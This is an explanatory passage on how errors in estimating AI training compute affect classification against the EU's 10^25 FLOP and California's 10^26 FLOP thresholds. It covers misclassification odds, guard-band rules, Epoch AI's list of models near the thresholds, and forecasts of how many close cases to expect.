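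| 10^26 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| One-third of the original model's compute | 18% to 62% | 8% to 133% |

The last row, for companies that modify another developer's model, has the widest bands because the compute figures for both the modification and the original model are estimates. If the modification estimate is 30% too low and the original estimate is 30% too high, the true ratio of modification compute to original compute is almost twice the reported one.

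Two of the Commission's eight sample models are within the 30% band around the 10^23 indicator, and six are within a factor of two of it. This clustering is expected, because the Commission used these models to choose the indicator.

The allowance sets how accurate the estimate must be but does not change the threshold. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold even if its provider reported 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith.

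### How often an estimate falls on the wrong side

The band shows where mistakes are possible, but not how likely they are. That takes an assumption about how errors are distributed. A common choice is log-normal error, in which the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the true value follows a bell curve centred on zero. An estimate is then as likely to be double the true value or more as to be half of it or less. For a model with true training compute T,

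chance of landing on the wrong side = Φ(−|ln(T ÷ threshold)| ÷ σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and σ is the spread of the errors.

The most accurate estimator of total operations in the previous section, the neural network that used power readings, had a median error of 10.4%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.154. If the true value is 1.2 × 10^25, the estimate falls below the 10^25 threshold about 12% of the time, because the natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, or 1.18 times σ. If instead 95% of estimates are within a factor of two of the true value, σ is 0.354 and the chance rises to 30%.

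Estimates based on benchmark scores are less accurate. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, uses them when a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models with known compute. It then estimates the new model's compute from its score on each benchmark and takes the median. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which gives a σ of about 0.81.

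| True training compute | Median error of 10.4% | Factor of two as a 95% bound | Benchmark scores, average factor of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^25 | 38% | 45% | 48% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% | 30% | 41% |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 0.4% | 13% | 31% |
| 2.0 × 10^25 | Under 0.1% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Each percentage is the chance that a model above the threshold appears to be below it. A model the same distance below the threshold has the same chance of appearing to be above it. For example, a true value of 8.3 × 10^24 has a 12% chance of appearing to be above the threshold with the best of the three estimators.

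Epoch's own test includes two such false alarms. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24. These were the only held-out models whose actual compute was between half the threshold and the threshold.

An estimator with a median error of 10.4% would meet the Commission's 30% standard about 94% of the time. But the 10.4% comes from a test on only two chips, and real errors probably include more extreme cases than a bell curve would predict. Under the factor-of-two curve, an almost tenfold gap like Model H's would practically never occur, yet it occurred in one of the Commission's eight examples. The table therefore best describes the error rate when nothing unusual has happened.

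### Random error and shared error

Some errors are random, such as noise in a power reading or a predictor's misjudgement of one type of layer. If several estimates have independent random errors, averaging them helps. For the model with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25, one estimate with a 10.4% median error is on the wrong side 12% of the time. The average of two is wrong 5% of the time, and the average of four 1%. (The average here is the geometric mean, which suits errors measured as ratios.)

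Choosing among the same estimates has the opposite effect. The Commission lets providers pick their method, so a provider could try several and report the lowest result. The lower of two independent estimates falls below the threshold 22% of the time, and the lowest of three does so 32% of the time. The Commission's guidelines ask for the provider's "best judgement", which should rule this out, but an outsider sees only the estimate the provider reports. A concordance check would leave less room for choice because it requires a figure from each of the two methods.

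Averaging does not reduce an error that all the estimates share. Suppose half of the variance (σ²) in each estimate comes from a common input, such as the number of training tokens. The average of two estimates is then wrong 9% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were independent, and adding more estimates that use the same input cannot bring the rate below about 5%. A deliberately false token count is the extreme case, because the developer chooses the size of the error and it affects every estimate that uses the count.

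Shared errors can also come from the formula. For DeepSeek-V3, the fullest count, which includes masked attention, was 31% above plain 6PD. A larger model with the same proportions and a full count of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a 6PD total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten analysts who applied 6PD correctly would all get this wrong figure, and their agreement would make it look more certain. The estimate would also narrowly miss the Commission's 30% margin.

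Most of the known faults in architecture-based counts, such as leaving out attention or discarded samples, make the total too low. The bell curve centred on zero therefore understates how often these counts fall short. Total chip-hours tend to overstate training compute, because they can include experiments and idle time. A checker who already has one architecture-based count learns more from a hardware record than from a second, more detailed count.

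### Rules for deciding close cases

Laboratories that test products against legal limits have the same problem. A common reference is JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology on measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment. Under the simplest rule in the guide, the inspector compares the measured value directly with the limit. The alternatives use a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the value at which the inspector acts. The margin can be on either side of the limit, depending on which mistake is worse. Police who ticket drivers only when the radar reading is well above the speed limit are using a guard band in the driver's favour.

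For training compute, a regulator could make the guard band wide enough that a model exactly on the threshold has only a 5% chance of the mistake the regulator most wants to avoid. With a 10.4% median error, the regulator would multiply or divide the threshold by 1.29, depending on which mistake that is.

| Rule | Treat the model as above 10^25 if the estimate exceeds | Chance of missing a model at 1.2 × 10^25 | Chance of flagging a model at 8.3 × 10^24 |
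|---|---|---|---|
| Compare directly | 1.0 × 10^25 | 12% | 12% |
| Guard band below the threshold | 7.8 × 10^24 | 0.2% | 68% |
| Guard band above the threshold | 1.29 × 10^25 | 68% | 0.2% |

A regulator that flags models below the threshold misses very few that belong above it. But developers whose models really are below it would have to answer questions or take on duties that the law does not impose on them, and the regulator would have more files to read. If estimates are accurate only to within a factor of two, the guard band would have to start at 5.6 × 10^24, so a developer could be almost 45% below the threshold and still be flagged.

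Flagging only models that are clearly above the threshold protects developers from false accusations and saves the regulator work. This approach suits fines, where the regulator should be confident that the developer broke the rule. If the regulator also used it to decide who must notify, it would in practice raise the threshold, and a developer that knew the margin could plan a training run to fit inside it.

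A regulator can also use the ambiguous band to decide who has to produce evidence. Models below the band are exempt, and the duties apply to models above it. If a model falls inside the band, the developer must show that its total training compute is under the threshold, for example with meter readings or checkpoints that the regulator can re-run. The developer pays for the better measurement, which is reasonable because it has the records. But the regulator still has to test the evidence, and small developers may find it harder to provide. Evidence that consists only of more statements by the developer adds little certainty.

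The EU's rebuttable presumption resembles this last rule, but only above the threshold. A provider above it bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission requires arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities. These arguments concern the model's capabilities, not the accuracy of the compute figure. The Commission does consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one whose model used 10^26.

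The EU compares the provider's compute estimate directly with the threshold, with one possible exception. Before training is complete, the Commission may expect a notification if the provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. If a provider forecasts 9.0 × 10^24, with a 10.4% median error and no other information, the chance that the true total will exceed 10^25 is about one in four, and it is unclear whether that counts as "reasonably likely".

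The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk on other criteria, and Erben and colleagues conclude that classification by compute doesn't need to be perfect. But the burden is then on the Commission, so a provider at 9.9 × 10^24 can wait for it to act, while one at 1.01 × 10^25 has to persuade it. That gives even an honest provider a reason to settle doubtful points in its own favour.

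Some of the uncertainty disappears once training ends. Erben and colleagues propose a first notification when the developer has allocated its chips (typically three to four weeks before training), a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. A provider whose estimate falls in the ambiguous band could notify provisionally and withdraw if the measured total was below the threshold. This would correct forecast errors, such as those caused by unexpected changes to the number of tokens, but not errors in the counting method.

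### Models near the thresholds

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list covers releases up to the middle of 2025 and counts a base model and its later variants as one model. 25 of the 33 have a numerical estimate. The table shows those within a factor of two of the European or the Californian threshold.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
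|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's announcement |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted by Epoch |
| Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and a cloud company's prices |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
| GLM-4 (0116) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
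| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Assumed growth from an earlier model |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware details |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data, while still in training |
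| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Assumed growth from an earlier model |

Nine of these models are near 10^25, and six of them are within the Commission's 30% band. Even a developer's own figure may not settle whether a model exceeds the threshold, as Inflection-2 shows. The Act's presumption applies to totals greater than 10^25, and a figure of 1.0 × 10^25, given to the two significant digits that the Commission requires in notifications, could mean any total from 9.95 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25.

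Inflection-2.5's classification depends on a judgement by Epoch. The developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, which would make Inflection-2.5 about 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks. This is a weak reason, since better training methods could also explain the improvement. Any error in the GPT-4 figure, which Epoch derived from reports about the hardware and the length of training, would also affect the estimate.

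Epoch estimated Mistral Large's training compute from chip-hours, which it calculated by dividing the known cost of training by a cloud company's hourly rate. If Mistral paid 10% more per hour than Epoch assumed, the estimate would drop to the threshold.

The list leaves out 22 models that Epoch thinks are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out. Some have estimates whose range of error includes the threshold. Others have no estimate, but they rank high on a leaderboard and their developers have enough chips. Eight of the 33 models on the list, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also have no estimate. Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

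In its wider database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it is accurate within a factor of three, "Likely" within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. With a factor of three, the ambiguous band would run from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which includes 14 of the 25 models with a figure. These estimates rely on public information, and their accuracy is roughly what an outsider without legal powers can achieve now. A regulator with the developer's file should do better.

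The largest models are now far above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one, so even an estimate from benchmark scores would almost certainly put it above the European threshold. Larger runs may have gone unreported, because developers seldom publish training compute.

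Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading developer's successive models pass through the factor-of-two band in about ten months and the 30% band in less than five. Models now near 10^25 are either from developers further behind or smaller models from the leading companies.

### How many close cases to expect

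Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They project the total compute available for AI, which grows by a factor of 4.1 a year in their median case. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, then divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

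| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning do not count models close to a threshold, but their results allow a rough estimate. Subtracting the second column from the first gives 38 models between 10^25 and 10^26 at the end of 2025 and 53 a year later, an increase of 15, followed by increases of 17 and 14 in the next two years. Their method spreads models about evenly over each tenfold range of compute. The factor-of-two band covers 60% of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, so about nine new models a year should fall within it, and about four within the 30% band. The same calculation gives similar numbers around 10^26.

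With about 15 models a year in each tenfold range, the misclassification rates imply the following numbers of mistakes per year for one threshold, in both directions combined.

| Estimator | Models on the wrong side each year |
|---|---|
| Median error of 10.4% | About 1 |
| Factor of two as a 95% bound | About 2 |
| Benchmark scores | About 4 |

These numbers are small enough for a regulator to examine every close case. A guard band below the threshold would also be manageable, adding about two models a year to the regulator's list with a 10.4% median error and about four with a factor-of-two error. The total number of models above 10^25 is a much bigger burden, because it keeps growing while the number of close cases stays roughly level.

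The forecast could be wrong in either direction. Kumar and Manning based it on Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the true number near 10^25 may be higher. They also leave out modified versions of existing models. But they count models released only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones, which the AI Act doesn't cover. When they applied their method to the years from 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals, though some were close to the edge.

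A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, ranging from 10 to 80 across its scenarios. Kumar and Manning's median for almost the same date is 24. Both forecasts use the same database, so any gaps in it affect both, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the change would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. It would do little to reduce the number of close cases, because about as many new models are likely to fall near 10^26 as near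 10^25.

The threshold could instead move with the largest training run, for example at one-tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year above such a threshold, with no upward trend. But the threshold would then be an estimate too. If the compute of the largest run and of the model in question are each known to within a factor of two, a model 20% above the threshold would appear to be below it 36% of the time, compared with 30% for a fixed threshold. An error in the figure for the largest run would also shift the threshold for every other developer. With Grok 4 as the largest run, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If Grok 4 actually used half that compute, the threshold should have been 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models between the two values would have been wrongly treated as below it.
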